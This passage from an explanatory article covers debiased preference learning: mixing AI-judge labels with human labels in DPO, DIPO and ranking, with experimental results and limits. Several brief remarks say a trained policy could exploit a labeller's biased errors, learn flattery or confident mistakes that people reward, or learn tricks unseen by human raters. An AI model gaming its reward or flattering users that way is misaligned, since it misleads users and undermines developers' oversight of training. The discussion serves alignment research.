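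Developers should also be careful about changing the sampling plan after seeing early results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume the plan doesn't depend on earlier preferences, and develops a version for rankings that allows such changes.

Some human judgements are cheaper than others. A content moderator could investigate a post fully, or just choose the better of two AI assessments of it. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split a budget between the two. The quick comparisons are worth buying if they provide enough information for their price, but they can't fully replace investigations. Without a meaningful share of true labels from those investigations, the estimate doesn't settle on the right value however much data the developer collects.

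A developer who can tolerate some wrong labels may save much more. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) routes each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. It cut annotation costs by 78.51% on standard benchmarks. But the remaining errors may be biased in the same direction, and a policy could learn to exploit them.

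### From evaluation to training

Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to DPO. Their debiased DPO starts with the ordinary loss on the AI-labelled pairs and subtracts an estimate of its bias from the human-labelled pairs:

corrected loss = average loss with AI labels − average of w · (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The first average is over the AI-labelled pairs. The second is over the human-labelled pairs, which the AI judge also labels. Each pair has a weight, w.

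A pair adds nothing to the second average when people and the judge agree on it. When they disagree, let m be the margin by which the policy favours the response people chose, measured as in the DPO formula. The loss is −log σ(−m) with the AI label and −log σ(m) with the human label, so the difference is m. Subtracting this difference rewards the policy for moving towards the human choice.

If people choose the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time and the AI labeller does so 65% of the time, pooling their labels only averages the two rates. The correction instead subtracts the 10-point difference, which brings the AI labeller's rate down to 55% however many AI labels there are.

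The weight w matters when the two sets contain different mixes of responses. If long responses make up 20% of the human-labelled set but 40% of the AI-labelled set, each long response in the human-labelled set should count double, and a pair of long responses should count four times. Xia and colleagues estimate these weights with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets.

They tested the method with deliberately biased judges. One favoured the first of two film reviews, another favoured longer summaries, and a third favoured dialogue that resembled its own writing. These judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. A sentiment model supplied the target labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summaries and dialogue, so no people labelled anything for these experiments. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels.

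The table shows win rates against the SFT model for reviews, and against responses from the original datasets for the other tasks. GPT-6 Luna was not used in training.

| Task and evaluator | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
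| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction helped in every row and closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to full target labelling. The gains on dialogue are small compared with the sampling error, and each figure comes from a single trained policy. On summaries, debiased DPO with 10% target labels did about as well as ordinary DPO with 30%. But even with 30% target labels, debiased DPO reached only 76.3% under Haiku, well short of the 81.6% reached with all target labels. The experiments didn't include a policy trained on only the 20% of target labels, so they don't show how much the AI labels contributed.

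A second method, DIPO (debiased identity preference optimisation), doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. It generates new responses throughout training, has the judge estimate how often people would prefer them to the reference model's responses, and corrects that estimate with the human-labelled pairs. Its results were less consistent. On summaries judged by GPT-6 Luna, DIPO scored 67.0%, against 67.7% for the uncorrected version. DIPO+, which adds a term based only on the target labels, did better than the uncorrected version on every task. But the extra term halves the effective KL penalty, so some of the improvement may come from letting the policy move further from the reference model.

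In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with real human labels, although their models generate images. They combined 1,250 human-labelled pairs with 3,750 pairs labelled by a model that agreed with people about 83% of the time. With one image generator, adding the AI labels without a correction slightly lowered PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference, from 21.76 to 21.71. With the correction, the score rose to 21.91, about the same as with 5,000 human labels (21.88).

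Human raters saw a larger difference. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected model to the uncorrected one 54.1% of the time, and the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one 54.0% of the time. By their judgement, the correction recovered perhaps half of what the missing human labels would have added.

### What the correction can't fix

The correction treats the human label as the truth. If people reward flattery or confident mistakes, a policy trained with the correction will learn to produce them. The correction can also make good AI labels worse. If an AI labeller notices an invented quotation that hurried annotators miss, the correction counts the disagreement as the labeller's bias and subtracts it. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to crowdworkers, whose labels may need correcting with a smaller set of expert labels.

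It also works poorly if the AI labeller has trained on the same human labels that the developer uses to measure its errors. The labeller may have memorised those labels, so it appears to make almost no mistakes and the correction shrinks towards zero. Pham and colleagues saw the smallest gain from their correction when the image model labelled its own training data. Keeping some human labels out of the labeller's training avoids the problem.

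A further difficulty is that the policy's responses change during training. Debiased DPO corrects the labels on a fixed set of responses, and in these experiments the AI-labelled ones came from the starting policy. DIPO reweights the human-labelled pairs as the policy changes, but this works only if those pairs include the kinds of response the policy now produces. Suppose one kind appears in 1% of 1,000 human-labelled examples but makes up half of the policy's current output. Ten examples, each weighted by 50, would then determine half of the correction.

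Xia and colleagues limit DIPO's weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 to prevent such extremes, but this also keeps the correction from fully following the policy. If the policy learns a trick that appears nowhere in the human-labelled set, reweighting that set can't reveal how people would judge it, so the developer has to show people the new responses.
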